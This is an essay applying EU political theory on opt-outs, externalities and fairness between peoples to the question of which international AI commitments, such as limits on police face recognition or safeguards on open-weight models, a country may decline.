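# Cross-border harm as the test of which AI commitments a country may opt out of

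## Opt-outs, peoples and effects on others

An opt-out from common rules on artificial intelligence (AI) is an exemption, agreed with the other members or claimed by the country itself, from a rule the others follow. In the European Union (EU), for example, Denmark has kept its own currency while most other members gave theirs up. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 41*, Denmark is also exempt from some of the EU AI Act's limits on how police may use biometric systems. Which AI rules a country should be free to leave is disputed, and one proposed test is whether leaving harms anyone abroad.

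A government might want to decide for itself whether police may use live face recognition on the country's streets, where software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Britain, which has left the EU and needs no exemption from its rules, is writing its own law on this. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. The planned law would let police use the technology only where officers believe wanted people could be present, and a new watchdog could go to court to stop forces that break the rules. The EU has a general ban with three narrow exceptions that member states may use, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes. Under either approach, most of the people who pass the cameras,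 and most of those who benefit from the arrests, live in the country and can vote out the government that chose the rule.

The other choice is whether a developer in the country may release a model without safeguards against helping people make weapons. Many developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the developer can no longer enforce safety controls after such a release. Countries already differ in how they treat this kind of release, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes China as having embraced it. People who misuse the model and their victims may live anywhere, so voters in the country of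 release share the risk with people who have no vote there.

The proposed test lets a people opt out of a shared rule if the effects of its choice stay within its borders, but not if the choice harms others. It seems to let each country decide for itself about face recognition but not opt out of the weapons safeguard.

This is still tentative. Foreign visitors walk through Croydon too, so the effects of the British choice do not stay entirely at home. Guerra warns that getting information out of a model is one small step towards a weapons attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and she says it is very hard to test how much a model helps along that whole path. The careless country therefore raises the chance of a disaster abroad, but by an amount that nobody can yet measure well. Even so, according to *A Pre-mortem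 on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Belfer Center paper, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major biological, chemical or cyber attack with AI help as a credible concern.

Guerra's team also tested several open-weight models and found that they were roughly comparable to the most advanced models and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. If that holds generally, requiring developers to train refusals into open models adds little safety, because users can remove them. Unless somebody invents safeguards that resist tampering, and Guerra is unsure that anyone will, the shared commitment would have to cover which models developers may publish at all. That would place a heavier burden on a country with an open-model industry and give it a stronger reason to want an opt-out.

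### The vocabulary, with the euro and the banks as examples

Most of the concepts come from the study of the EU, and the euro illustrates nearly all of them. The EU's members created the currency through the Maastricht Treaty. Danish voters rejected the treaty in a referendum, and Denmark then secured an opt-out from the currency. The United Kingdom also negotiated one. Sweden never obtained a formal exemption, but it stopped preparing for the euro after its voters rejected the currency, and it has stayed out.

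The Danes who voted are a people, or demos, in the sense that political theorists use: a political community that governs itself. A political order in which several peoples, or demoi, govern together without becoming one people is a demoicracy. The EU is the usual example, since Danes and Germans elect their own parliaments and also make law together. Within a single people, a majority can bind a dissenting minority, as a national parliament binds a town that voted the other way. Wholly separate states can each refuse whatever they like. A people in a demoicracy has neither power outright, so the peoples need some principle for deciding who may opt out of what.

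Under differentiated integration, some members of a union do not follow a given rule, or some non-members do. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, in *Differentiated Integration in the European Union*, apply the term to the euro, which some members do not use, and to the EU's internal market, many of whose rules non-members have adopted. Norway, for example, is in the market but not in the EU. Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and Rittberger (2014), in *The European Union as a System of Differentiated Integration*, looked at 18 policy areas and found that since the mid-1990s more than half of them have had members outside, non-members inside, or both. The euro started in 1999 with 11 of the EU's 15 members and had 18 of 28 by 2014.

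Some countries outside a shared rule want to join but cannot, for instance because they do not meet the economic criteria for adopting the euro. In *Fairness for Outsiders*, Heermann, Leuffen and Schüssler (2022) distinguish these countries from those that stay out to protect their sovereignty. The same distinction applies to AI. A government that lacks the staff to inspect advanced models needs help more than a ruling on whether it may opt out.

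The remaining terms come from banking supervision. Suppose a government lets its banks take large risks with thin reserves. The banks and their owners profit in good years, but in a bad year one bank fails, panic spreads, and a bank in another country that never did business with the failed one loses its depositors. That loss is an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others who did not make it, which prices do not reflect. *Differentiated integration in the European Union* (Leruth and Lord, 2015) describes how systemic risk, the danger that a single folly can bring down a whole financial system, led the euro countries to move part of their bank supervision to the European level. They call this arrangement the banking union.

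Interdependence is the degree to which results in one country depend on what other countries do. Norway does about 75 per cent of its external trade with the EU, according to Schimmelfennig and colleagues, so its economy depends heavily on rules that others write. The test should distinguish interdependence from externalities. Schimmelfennig and colleagues class a policy area as highly interdependent if it has a lot of cross-border exchange, large economies of scale, or important externalities. Two countries can therefore depend on each other deeply through trade that benefits both, and one of them can keep its own currency without harming the other. High interdependence is a reason to look for harm, but it does not show that harm exists.

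A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one party's use does not diminish. Stable financial markets come close. If common supervision keeps a large bank from collapsing, Danish savers benefit as well as German ones. A club good is a benefit that members share and can deny to others. For example, firms in euro countries avoid the cost of changing money when they trade with one another, while a Danish firm still has to pay it. Public goods allow free-riding. A country free-rides if it benefits from stable markets but pays nothing towards the supervisors and rescue funds that help keep them stable.

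### Who harms or helps whom

The external effects of opt-outs can run in three directions, with a different grievance in each, but they are often discussed as a single subject.

Cooperation among some countries can harm those left out. When a group of European states abolished passport checks between them in the Schengen area, they tightened controls at the outer border, which made travel slower and harder for people from countries outside it. David Cameron, as British prime minister, similarly worried that closer integration among the euro countries would harm Britain, which was then still in the EU. Here the country with the opt-out is the one harmed, or thinks it is.

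Cooperation among insiders can also benefit outsiders, who then free-ride. Common bank supervision, for example, benefits neighbours that have not joined. The insiders have a complaint about fairness, because they carry a burden that outsiders escape. But an outsider leaves them no worse off than if it did not exist, and it could settle the complaint by contributing its share.

Outsiders' conduct can also harm insiders. If a country outside the banking union supervises its banks badly and one of them fails, the crisis can spread to members that supervised their own banks well, undermining the stability they had worked to protect.

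Heermann and colleagues described both harm to outsiders and free-riding by outsiders, and tested how much citizens mind each. In February and March 2021 they showed people in eight EU countries hypothetical plans for some members to integrate further without the rest. They varied whether a plan would hurt, help or not affect the countries left out, and whether the respondent's own country took part. Harm to outsiders cut support considerably, even among people whose own country would not suffer. Benefits to outsiders had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that Europeans object much more to harming their neighbours than to letting them benefit without taking part. The experiment did not include plans in which the outsiders caused the harm, so it leaves open how the same people would judge a country that stays out and endangers the rest.

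A single policy can also let each group of countries affect the others. Lord, in *Can Monetary Union be a Non-arbitrary form of Differentiated Integration?*, argues that countries in the euro, countries outside it and countries waiting to join can all arbitrarily dominate one another. His broader proposal, to judge opt-outs by how well they manage such effects, is the closest in the European literature to the cross-border harm test for AI.

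Safeguards against catastrophic misuse mostly address harm that outsiders' conduct does to insiders. Suppose thirty countries forbid their developers to publish models that give real help with biological weapons, but a neighbouring country stays out and a company there publishes one. People inside the thirty countries can download it as easily as anyone else, so the thirty get much less safety from restricting their own developers. The outsider also free-rides, because its residents are safer when other countries show restraint. The insiders may do harm of their own if they punish the outsider by cutting off its trade. But the main grievance is the danger, and payment would not remove it, because the weights would still be on the internet even if the outsider paid its share of the thirty countries' inspection costs.

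### Two meanings of "untenable"

People who think no country could stay out of such an agreement may call an opt-out untenable, which can mean two things. It can mean that the opt-out is unstable, because the country will join later or the arrangement will break down. This is a prediction, and historical evidence can support or weaken it. It can also mean that the opt-out is unjustified because it wrongs other people, whether or not it lasts. This moral judgement depends on what the opt-out does to others and what the country owes them.

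Denmark's exemption from the euro has lasted since the 1990s, so it is stable in any ordinary sense, but that does not show whether it is fair to the countries that use the euro. An opt-out can also be unstable even though there is nothing wrong with it. A country might stay out of a currency union, harm nobody, and join ten years later because its exporters are tired of paying to change money.

An opt-out can be stable and still be wrong, for a systematic reason. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig report the work of Alkuin Kölliker, a political scientist who compared 15 cases of differentiated integration. He found that outsiders tend to join when insiders can withhold the benefits from them, and tend to stay out when the benefits reach them anyway. (Some stay out even when benefits are withheld, as Denmark has with the euro.) A country that hosts an AI developer and opts out keeps the company's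 revenue and enjoys whatever safety the insiders' restraint produces. Unless the insiders find something to withhold, it has little reason ever to sign.

Confusing the two claims leads to errors in both directions. A government that assumes an unjustified opt-out must be unstable may wait for the outsider to join when nothing is pushing it to. A government that sees European opt-outs last peacefully for decades may conclude that its own is justified. The claims are easy to confuse, even when reading careful scholarship. Schimmelfennig argues that conditions for differentiated integration are best where externalities between insiders and outsiders are low, to explain when states will manage to agree on it. The test for AI commitments uses nearly the same condition to decide when a country is entitled to stay out, which needs a separate argument.

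## The argument for letting harm to others set the limit

Christopher Lord, a political theorist at the University of Oslo, made this argument about the EU in 2015. He proposed judging differentiated integration by "how well it improves the management of externalities between member states" (quoted by Heermann and colleagues). On this view, members may live under different rules as long as they do not harm one another.

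Lord started from freedom, democracy and justice, and claimed that a people cannot secure any of them while others can harm it at will. Suppose a factory poisons a river just upstream of a border. The farmers downstream lose some freedom, because somebody in another country has in effect decided what they can grow. They can elect a parliament that promises clean water, but the parliament cannot deliver it, so their votes have less effect. They also bear the damage while other people take the profits, which most theories of justice would condemn.

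Lord's standard gives people with very different politics something to agree on. A voter who cares mainly about free markets and one who cares mainly about equality will disagree about nearly everything the downstream country's parliament does, but both need it to be able to act. But people can share the standard and still disagree about what counts as harm. A government that finds mockery of its religion unbearable may regard a foreign chatbot that writes such mockery as a harm from abroad, while its neighbour calls the same output free speech.

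Lord also argued that a government's duty to its own voters, the usual defence of an opt-out, can require it to cooperate. If a government owes its voters clean water and cannot supply it alone, it owes them cooperation with the country upstream. Staying out would then fail its own public, whatever it owes to foreigners. Lord left open how much states owe one another beyond this. He suggested looking at the rights they grant each other while they manage cross-border effects, and used the banking union as his example.

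Under this argument, the downstream country has a strong reason to cooperate and the upstream country has a weak one, because the upstream public drinks clean water and shares in the profits. A country that hosts an AI developer is somewhere in between, since its own residents could also die in an attack that the developer's model made easier. If the country had 50 million people, less than one per cent of the world's population, and the danger were spread evenly, a government that counted only its own citizens would ignore more than 99 per cent of the expected deaths while collecting tax on the developer's profits.

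Lord (2021) argues in *Autonomy or Domination?* that each European democracy should have the greatest autonomy compatible with the greatest possible autonomy for all of them. A people that claims an opt-out because peoples should govern themselves cannot consistently use it to stop another people from governing itself.

Other scholars have reached a similar limit by starting with the country that causes the harm. Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer, in *From Intergovernmental Bargaining to Deliberative Political Processes* (1997), argued that national democracy has a built-in fault, because a parliament answers to its own voters and has few means of taking account of the people abroad whom its decisions affect. They thought European law partly corrected this. West Germany, for instance, required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out a weaker French blackcurrant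 liqueur. French distillers had no vote in Germany, but in 1979 the European Court of Justice made the German government justify the rule, and found its reasons inadequate.

Richard Bellamy, a political theorist at University College London, compares such spillovers to coercion, because one people's choice can force another into a position its voters never chose. If a country lets its companies publish AI models good at breaking into computer systems, neighbouring governments may have to spend money on defending against attacks that their voters wanted for hospitals. Their parliaments still vote on the budget, but they have fewer options because of the other country's decision.

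### Clubs, fish stocks and public goods

In his 2021 article, Lord also made the standard more precise by considering what kind of good the countries want to produce together. For club goods, he thinks democracies often need to be free to form groups of their choice. Bellamy and Kröger (2021), in *Differentiated integration as a fair scheme of cooperation*, explain that each new member helps to pay for a club, but a more varied membership makes the club fit each member's wishes less closely. At some point a smaller club serves its members better. Suppose several governments agree to accept one another's safety tests of AI systems, so that a developer has to pass only once. A country that prefers its own tests can stay out. Its developers then pay for testing twice, and the members lose little.

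Public goods are different, and so are common-pool goods such as fish stocks, which are open to everyone but leave less for the rest each time somebody uses them. If five countries limit their catch and a sixth does not, the sixth country's boats take the fish that the five left in the sea. Lord thinks opt-outs may need limits for both kinds of good, again because of each government's duties at home. Governments owe their own publics rights, justice and democracy, and sometimes they can secure these only if other countries do their share.

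Safeguards against catastrophic misuse of AI resemble a public good. Everyone is safer when developers do not publish models that give real help with weapons, and no government can limit that safety to its own citizens. On Lord's account, countries should have much less freedom to opt out of these safeguards than to leave the testing club.

Countries may still have some freedom over how they meet the duty to prevent harm abroad. Bellamy and Kröger accept that every state must act where inaction would lead to violations of basic rights, and they give climate change as an example. But it does not follow that every state must act through the common institution, unless nothing else would work. A country could refuse to sign an AI agreement and ban the releases it prohibits under domestic law. If it enforced that law as well as the members enforce theirs, its absence from the agreement would not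 make anyone abroad less safe. Other governments might find it harder to check what the country was doing, which is a real problem, but a less serious one than a dangerous release. The harm test therefore has to be applied to a country's conduct, and its refusal to sign a treaty is poor evidence of that conduct.

The size of the duty can also differ. Bellamy and Kröger point to the Paris Agreement on climate change, which gives developing countries partial exemptions because they industrialised later, polluted less and have less money. A poorer country might similarly owe less towards the cost of testing AI models. The same reasoning would not justify letting it publish a dangerous model, since a model released from a poor country can do as much damage as one from a rich country.

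Lord describes the wrong in all these cases as domination. In the republican tradition of political thought, one person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in their life, even without using it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. According to Heermann and colleagues, Lord sees insiders as dominating outsiders when they impose burdens on them, and outsiders as dominating insiders when they free-ride on their efforts.

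Domination seems too strong a word for ordinary free-riding. A householder who enjoys the street lamps without paying for them has no power over the neighbours who do pay. The word fits much better if the free-rider can make the others give up or wreck what they have built. If thirty countries hold back dangerous models and one country outside the agreement could release one at any time, that country has power over the thirty even in years when it releases nothing. On this reading, the opt-out could be unjustified before it has harmed anybody. A test that required actual damage would miss this, and it would be a bad idea to wait for damage from biological weapons.

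### Fairness between peoples and between citizens

Bellamy and Kröger derive a limit on opt-outs from a theory of fairness. They borrow the idea of a fair scheme of cooperation from the American political philosopher John Rawls. The rules of such a scheme do not favour any one reasonable way of life, and everyone who does their part benefits.

Rawls expected far more of fellow citizens than of separate peoples. Citizens of the same state owe one another equal basic liberties and real equality of opportunity, and should accept inequalities only if these help the worst off. Separate peoples should honour basic human rights, respect one another's independence, keep their treaties, and help societies too burdened to run just institutions.

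The EU has features of both. Its member states made the treaties as peoples, and can leave. But a Dane or German also has rights as an EU citizen, such as the right to vote for the European Parliament. Bellamy and Kröger therefore want opt-outs to be fair to both peoples and citizens.

Bellamy and Kröger allow a country to stay out of a policy that offends its constitution or that its voters do not support. Sweden, for example, has an exemption for snus, a moist oral tobacco, and they think such exemptions can make it easier for a country to take part in the EU. But an opt-out must not diminish the self-rule of other peoples, for example through harmful side effects that undermine what those peoples have decided to protect. The same condition applies to countries that integrate further and leave others behind.

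If the parties are citizens of one union, the terms are stricter. A country could not opt out to avoid contributing to policies that help the poorest members, or solely to gain a competitive advantage. A government that left a set of AI safety rules to lure developers away from stricter countries would therefore be treating fellow EU citizens unfairly, even if the models those developers built there were harmless. The case against leaving for this reason would be weaker between separate peoples, because losing some companies to a rival does not normally stop a people from governing itself.

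Bellamy and Kröger's combined view falls somewhere between the two. They call an opt-out unfair if it reduces citizens' exercise of basic political and civil rights, in their own state or in the EU. They also want the arrangement to make at least one member state better off and none worse off, without reducing the social entitlements of the poorest citizens. A worldwide agreement on AI would have no common parliament or citizenship, so Rawls's shorter list of principles for peoples seems a better guide to it. Even that list leaves room for a rule against undermining another people's self-government.

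### A say for everyone affected

Another remedy for decisions that affect people abroad is to give those people a vote. The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in making it. This sounds like a basic democratic idea, and it would give foreigners much more than the harm test does.

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), objected to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. He gave the example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision will change all of their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), raised the more technical problem that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and on what they might have decided instead, so nobody can draw up the list of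 voters beforehand. Goodin still took the principle seriously, and concluded that it would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

The harm test avoids the worst of this because it protects foreigners without giving them a vote. The rejected suitors have no complaint under it, since disappointing someone is not the same as wronging them. Protection may also be worth more to a small people than a vote, since five million Danes could lose every worldwide ballot on open-weight models. The test's drawback is that it needs an account of which effects are wrongs, and the fact that a decision affects someone does not provide one.

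David Held, a British political theorist who wanted democracy to work at every level from the city to the world, tried to sort issues by degree. In *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995) he proposed three tests for deciding which level of government should deal with a problem:

- extensiveness: how many people, inside and outside the country, the problem significantly affects
- intensity: how severely it affects them
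- comparative efficiency: whether governments at a lower level could deal with it satisfactorily by themselves

The Croydon cameras affect few people abroad, and not severely, and British authorities can regulate them without help from other governments. Help with biological weapons could kill people in every country, and no single government can stop developers elsewhere from providing it.

Held's third test, comparative efficiency, adds a point that Lord's argument can easily leave out. Even real harm abroad is a poor reason for a shared rule that would not reduce it. If users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models as cheaply as RAND's tests suggested, a treaty that only required developers to build them in would do badly on this test, and a country that stayed out would add very little danger.

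### What European voters object to

Lord's claim that people with different values can share his standard is partly a claim about real people, and the experiment by Heermann and colleagues gives some evidence on it. Each of their 10,813 respondents read one invented plan in which a minority of EU countries did not join the rest. The researchers varied five features of the plan at random. Besides the side effects on the minority and whether the respondent's own country belonged to it, these were:

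- the subject: relocating refugees, a European minimum wage, joint military units or a tax on digital services
- the reason: the minority objected on grounds of sovereignty, or did not meet the criteria for joining
- consent: the minority approved or disapproved of the others going ahead

Respondents then rated their support from 0 to 10. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could attribute differences in average support to the features of the plans.

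Negative side effects on the minority lowered support by 0.90 points. In the baseline case of the researchers' main model, support fell from 5.43, just above the middle of the scale, to about 4.5, just below it. Positive side effects raised support by 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The drop was almost the same whether the respondent's own country was in the minority (0.90) or taking part (0.91).

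People who thought European integration should go further rated the harmful plans 0.91 lower, and people who thought it had already gone too far rated them 0.78 lower. The two groups reacted to harm in much the same way even though they disagree about what the EU is for, which is roughly what Lord would predict. Consent made almost no difference across the whole sample, although supporters of integration liked a plan slightly better if the minority disapproved of it.

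The effect is modest, at about a third of the typical gap between an individual's answer and the model's prediction. All the features that were varied, together with the respondent's country, explained only about four per cent of the variation in answers.

These figures come from the 2022 conference paper. The journal version, *Differentiation, dominance and fairness in the European Union* (Heermann, Leuffen and Schüssler, 2024), reports the same reaction to harm, alongside broad support for differentiated integration in general. *All on board?* (de Blok, Heermann and colleagues, 2024) found that a majority of citizens care how inclusive such arrangements are, but also support limiting the number of vetoes. Europeans may want to protect the countries left out without letting each of them block everything.

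The experiment is weaker evidence for the limit that matters most with AI, because none of the plans had outsiders harming insiders, as a country that leaves the weapons safeguard would. Respondents probably mind harm in both directions, but they might judge a small country that resists a large majority more leniently than a majority that hurts a small country. The researchers also did not tell respondents what the side effects were, or how large or likely they were, so respondents never had to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

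The finding on free-riding is also uncertain because, as Heermann and colleagues warn, their respondents read only about positive effects on the minority and may not have connected these with countries benefiting from others' efforts. Respondents could well have answered differently if they had been told whose efforts produced the benefits.

### Wrongs that stay inside the border

The main objection to the harm test is that it would permit terrible things. Suppose a government combines street cameras, phone records and software that predicts behaviour to follow the members of one religious minority wherever they go. The minority lives entirely inside the country, and nobody abroad loses money or safety. If harm to foreigners is the only limit, the government may opt out of a shared ban on such systems, just as Sweden opts out of the rules on snus.

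Schimmelfennig, in *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union*, notes that people generally regard it as illegitimate for human rights or the rule of law to apply in some member states and not in others, even if this would create no externalities. He reports this judgement, without defending it, to explain why governments cannot use opt-outs to settle every dispute. He is also describing a union whose members signed up to common values when they joined, and a worldwide AI agreement would include governments that never did. Still, it would be hard to call the harm test a full account of justified opt-outs if it cannot explain why opting out of human rights or the rule of law seems so plainly wrong.

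The test would often rule out the opt-out, but for the wrong reason. As a defender of the test could point out, persecution rarely affects only one country. People flee across the border, and companies sell the surveillance software to other governments. Inside the EU, courts enforce one another's judgments, so a government that corrupts its judges also affects people in other member states. But by this reasoning, a government that closed its borders and kept the software to itself would be doing nothing objectionable, even though the people it was watching would be worse off than before.

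Another reply is to count the minority as "others". The test protects people who suffer from a choice they did not make, and the minority did not choose to have the government follow them. This keeps everything under a single principle, but it covers far too much. The losers of every election have to obey laws and pay taxes they voted against. If each of them counted as an outside party, no decision would be purely domestic and no country could opt out of anything.

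The reply works better for minorities that are peoples in their own right and govern themselves through their own institutions. Bellamy and Kröger mention that Spain and Belgium already give some communities special powers because of differences in culture and language. If the Spanish government imposed a surveillance system on Catalonia alone, it would be fairly natural to say that one people was harming another. Most minorities are not peoples in this sense. For example, a small church might have a few thousand members scattered across a country's cities, and they need protection at least as much.

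Bellamy and Kröger propose the remaining option, a separate minimum of rights. They hold that no government may use an opt-out to diminish the self-rule of the people it represents, or to infringe the basic rights that belong to an association of democratic states. They find this minimum already in the EU's conditions for new members and in Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, which lets the other members act against one that seriously breaches the common values.

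Part of the floor follows from self-rule, the same idea that supports the harm test. A government claims an opt-out in the name of its people, but it cannot honestly say they made the choice if it watches some of them so closely that they no longer dare to organise, publish or vote as they wish. An appeal to self-rule therefore cannot justify an opt-out that destroys self-rule, whether at home or abroad.

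This does not cover a majority that leaves a minority's votes and newspapers alone but records where the minority's members pray and whom they marry. That surveillance is still wrong, and to rule it out, the floor has to include rights such as privacy and equal treatment for their own sake.

Those rights bring back some of the disagreement that Lord hoped to avoid, because people who differ about values would have to agree on some of them. EU members have done so on paper, in their treaties and their Charter of Fundamental Rights. Governments elsewhere have agreed on less, and many ignore what they have signed. A worldwide AI agreement would probably have to settle for something like Rawls's short list, in which peoples honour basic human rights and otherwise respect one another's independence. Using AI to hunt down and silence a minority would violate even that list. British voters would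 still decide whether the police in Croydon may scan passers-by for wanted people.

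## Which effects count and how large they must be

Almost every choice a country makes affects somebody abroad. Dani Rodrik, an economist at Harvard, gives six examples in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place* (2019): education policy, speed limits, petrol taxes, farm subsidies, tariffs on cars, and tax havens. Better schools change which goods a country makes well, which affects the prices its competitors can charge. A lower speed limit reduces demand for oil, which changes the world price. Governments usually treat schools, speed limits and petrol taxes as domestic matters and negotiate with each other over the other three.

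Like other domestic policies, a country's AI policy can affect people abroad. If British police buy thousands of face recognition cameras, the price Danish police pay for theirs may change. If every effect of this kind counted, no country could opt out of any AI commitment under the harm test.

Rodrik finds that neither the size of a policy's effects abroad, nor the harm it does there, nor its purpose explains why governments treat some policies as international matters and leave others to each country. American petrol taxes probably move world markets more than a small country's car tariffs, but only the tariffs are treated as an international matter. Governments restrict export subsidies for farm products even though these make food cheaper for the rest of the world as a whole. School spending is left to each country, although politicians often defend it as a way to compete abroad. He concludes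 that many policies became international matters by accident or through lobbying. A test for AI opt-outs needs a better reason for counting some effects and ignoring others.

### Sorting the effects

*Externality* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine, offers a way to narrow the list. It calls an externality potentially relevant if the person affected would like the other party to behave differently, and Pareto-relevant only if some change would make the affected person better off without making the other party worse off. Suppose the fans of a data centre keep a village across the border awake, at a cost to the village of 3. If quieter fans would cost the owner 5, the noise is potentially relevant but not Pareto-relevant, because no bargain could satisfy both sides. If quieter fans would cost 2, the noise is Pareto-relevant, because the village could pay for them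 and still gain.

This shows which effects are worth removing, but it doesn't distinguish legitimate preferences from illegitimate ones. A government that hates its neighbour's religion also wants the neighbour to behave differently, and might pay for that change. The harm test needs a further principle to decide which complaints should count.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the usual starting point. Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. He was writing mainly about individuals, but he applied the idea to a community when he discussed the Mormons of Utah, whose polygamy many of his readers wanted to suppress. Mill disliked polygamy too. He thought the Mormons should nevertheless live under whatever laws they pleased, provided that they committed no aggression against other nations and let dissatisfied members leave. (He did not extend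 this respect to everyone. Mill had spent his career at the East India Company, and he thought despotism acceptable for peoples he called barbarians.)

Physical harm and threats to security clearly count under Mill's principle. AI is a harder case because a country that allows the release of a dangerous model does not itself attack anyone. Someone else has to misuse the model. Mill considered a similar problem with the sale of poisons. He wrote that a ban would be right if people bought poison only to commit murder, but that it would also prevent innocent uses. He suggested instead that sellers label the product and record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose.

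A company that runs a model on its own computers could keep a register much like Mill's, but one that publishes the weights cannot, because anyone can copy the file and pass it on. Without Mill's compromise, a government has to either allow the release, with both its innocent and criminal uses, or block it and prevent both.

Effects that work only through prices should normally not count. If a country opts out of a costly paperwork rule and its developers sell their chatbots for less, rival companies abroad lose sales, but customers gain by paying less. Mill thought that people who lose to a competitor, such as candidates in a competitive examination, have no right to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Rodrik notes that a country that cuts its tariffs can also hurt competitors, by driving up the price of what they import, and that nobody proposes to restrict tariff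 cuts for that reason.

The exception is a country large enough to set the price. If one country made nearly all the world's advanced AI chips and limited exports to raise their price, it would gain at its customers' expense and leave the world with fewer chips. This is much closer to monopoly pricing than to success in fair competition.

Competitive pressure to lower standards is harder to classify. A government may weaken strict rules because it fears that developers will move abroad. Nobody has forced it to, and a country with lower taxes or cheaper electricity exerts the same kind of pressure. Rodrik's treatment of tax havens suggests where to draw a line. He treats Ireland's low corporate tax as a domestic choice with side effects, because it may attract real factories and offices. A pure tax haven, such as the Cayman Islands, attracts profits that exist there only on paper, and earns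 its revenue by helping companies escape taxes in the countries where they do business.

An AI haven would work in the same way. A developer would register there, keep its staff and customers in stricter countries, and avoid those countries' rules. This avoidance should count against an opt-out. If the developer actually moves and its models endanger nobody, the stricter countries lose tax revenue and jobs but have no claim under the harm test. If the models are dangerous, the danger already counts as physical harm, and counting competitive pressure would count the same harm twice. Evidence is needed to show how strongly AI developers and governments feel this pressure.

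Mere disapproval should not count. Mill observed that some people feel injured by any conduct they find distasteful. He argued that weighing their feelings equally with those of the person they disapprove of is like weighing a thief's wish for a purse equally with the owner's wish to keep it. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen described a further problem, using the example of a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

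If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, the lewd man reads it and the prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. Sen showed that no ranking of the three outcomes (the prude reads it, the lewd man reads it, or neither does) can be consistent with both each man's say over his own reading and the preference they share. The conflict arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. In a later paper, Sen suggested that a person who values other people's liberty may have such preferences and still not want them to count.

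Countries can also have preferences about how people live elsewhere. A devout country might care more about stopping its neighbour's citizens from using AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or lovers, than about almost anything at home. If frustrating that wish counted as a harm, the neighbour could make its own rules only on matters to which no other country objected. The devout country can still ban the companions at home and refuse to buy them. Rodrik makes a similar distinction about goods made by slaves, arguing that a country may keep them out because of its own moral standards, which is different from imposing those standards on others.

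Excluding foreign disapproval from the effects that count does not weaken the separate minimum of rights. A government that uses AI to persecute a minority wrongs the people it persecutes, whether or not any foreigner is offended.

### Rodrik's three kinds of policy, and his critics

Spillovers are all effects that cross borders, including those that work through prices. Rodrik addresses the problem they pose by asking what a government would do if it pursued only its own country's interest. He thinks this goes badly enough in two situations to justify binding global rules.

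One is a global public good, and Rodrik's main example is climate change. Suppose there are a hundred equal countries, and one unit of pollution control costs the country that imposes it 0.1 but produces a total benefit of 1, shared equally among them. Each country gets back only 0.01 from its own effort, so none acts, although all would gain if everyone did.

The other is a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, which benefits the home country only because it harms others, and wastes something in the process. Suppose a tariff of size *t* transfers *t* from the foreign economy to the home economy, because foreign sellers have to cut their prices, but also wastes *t*²/2 at home. Each country does best by setting *t* at 1, whatever the other does. If both do so, the transfers cancel out and each country has wasted half a unit. Both would be better off under a treaty that set the tariffs at zero. Rodrik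 can think of only four straightforward economic examples: tariffs of this kind, international monopolies or cartels, attempts to create jobs by running a trade surplus at other countries' expense, and pure tax havens.

Some countries would lose from a rule even in these cases. Rodrik points out that cartel members and tax havens would be poorer under global rules and have no incentive to join. Their opt-outs would be unjustified but could still be stable.

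Rodrik argues that most other disputed policies either do some good at home or are beggar-thyself policies, whose costs fall mainly on the country that adopts them. His examples include weak patent protection, European bans on hormone-fed beef, rules that require companies to store data locally, and lax financial regulation. In *The Globalization Paradox* (2013), a short reply to two critics of his book of that name, he wrote that "democracies are entitled to their mistakes". American regulators who allowed the excesses before 2008 damaged the American economy first, and he thinks they needed a better sense of the national interest more than global rules.

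Iceland's bank failures in 2008 show how much the words "mainly" and "first" matter. The country's three largest banks were many times larger than its economy, and British and Dutch savers had put billions into them. Icelanders suffered badly when the banks failed, but the British and Dutch governments had to rescue savers who had no vote on how Iceland supervised its banks.

Where AI safeguards belong also depends on how the harm is divided between countries. Suppose a release is worth *B* to the country that allows it and brings an expected loss of *L* to the world, and a fraction *s* of the loss falls at home. A government that counts only its own citizens allows the release whenever *B* is larger than *sL*, but the world loses whenever *B* is smaller than *L*. If *L* is 100 and half the loss falls at home, the government allows releases that leave the world worse off when *B* is between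 50 and 100. If one per cent falls at home, it does so when *B* is between 1 and 100. A lax rule on models that help people make weapons is not a beggar-thy-neighbour policy, because the developer's revenue doesn't depend on anyone being hurt. For most countries it looks like a failure to supply a global public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a report published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, collects statements that call AI safety in general a global public good. The label fits some parts of AI safety much better than others, since a chatbot that gives its own country's citizens bad tax advice endangers nobody else.

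*Beggar-Thy-Neighbor vs. Protectionism as Frameworks for the Trading System* (2024), a lawyer's response to a later article by Rodrik, doubts that his idea could be written into law. It asks how a tribunal would establish that a benefit was "made possible only by" harm to others, and how it would decide whether a benefit to one industry counts as a benefit to the country. The lawyer prefers a rule against protectionism, meaning policies intended to give domestic firms an advantage over foreign ones, because trade tribunals already know how to apply it.

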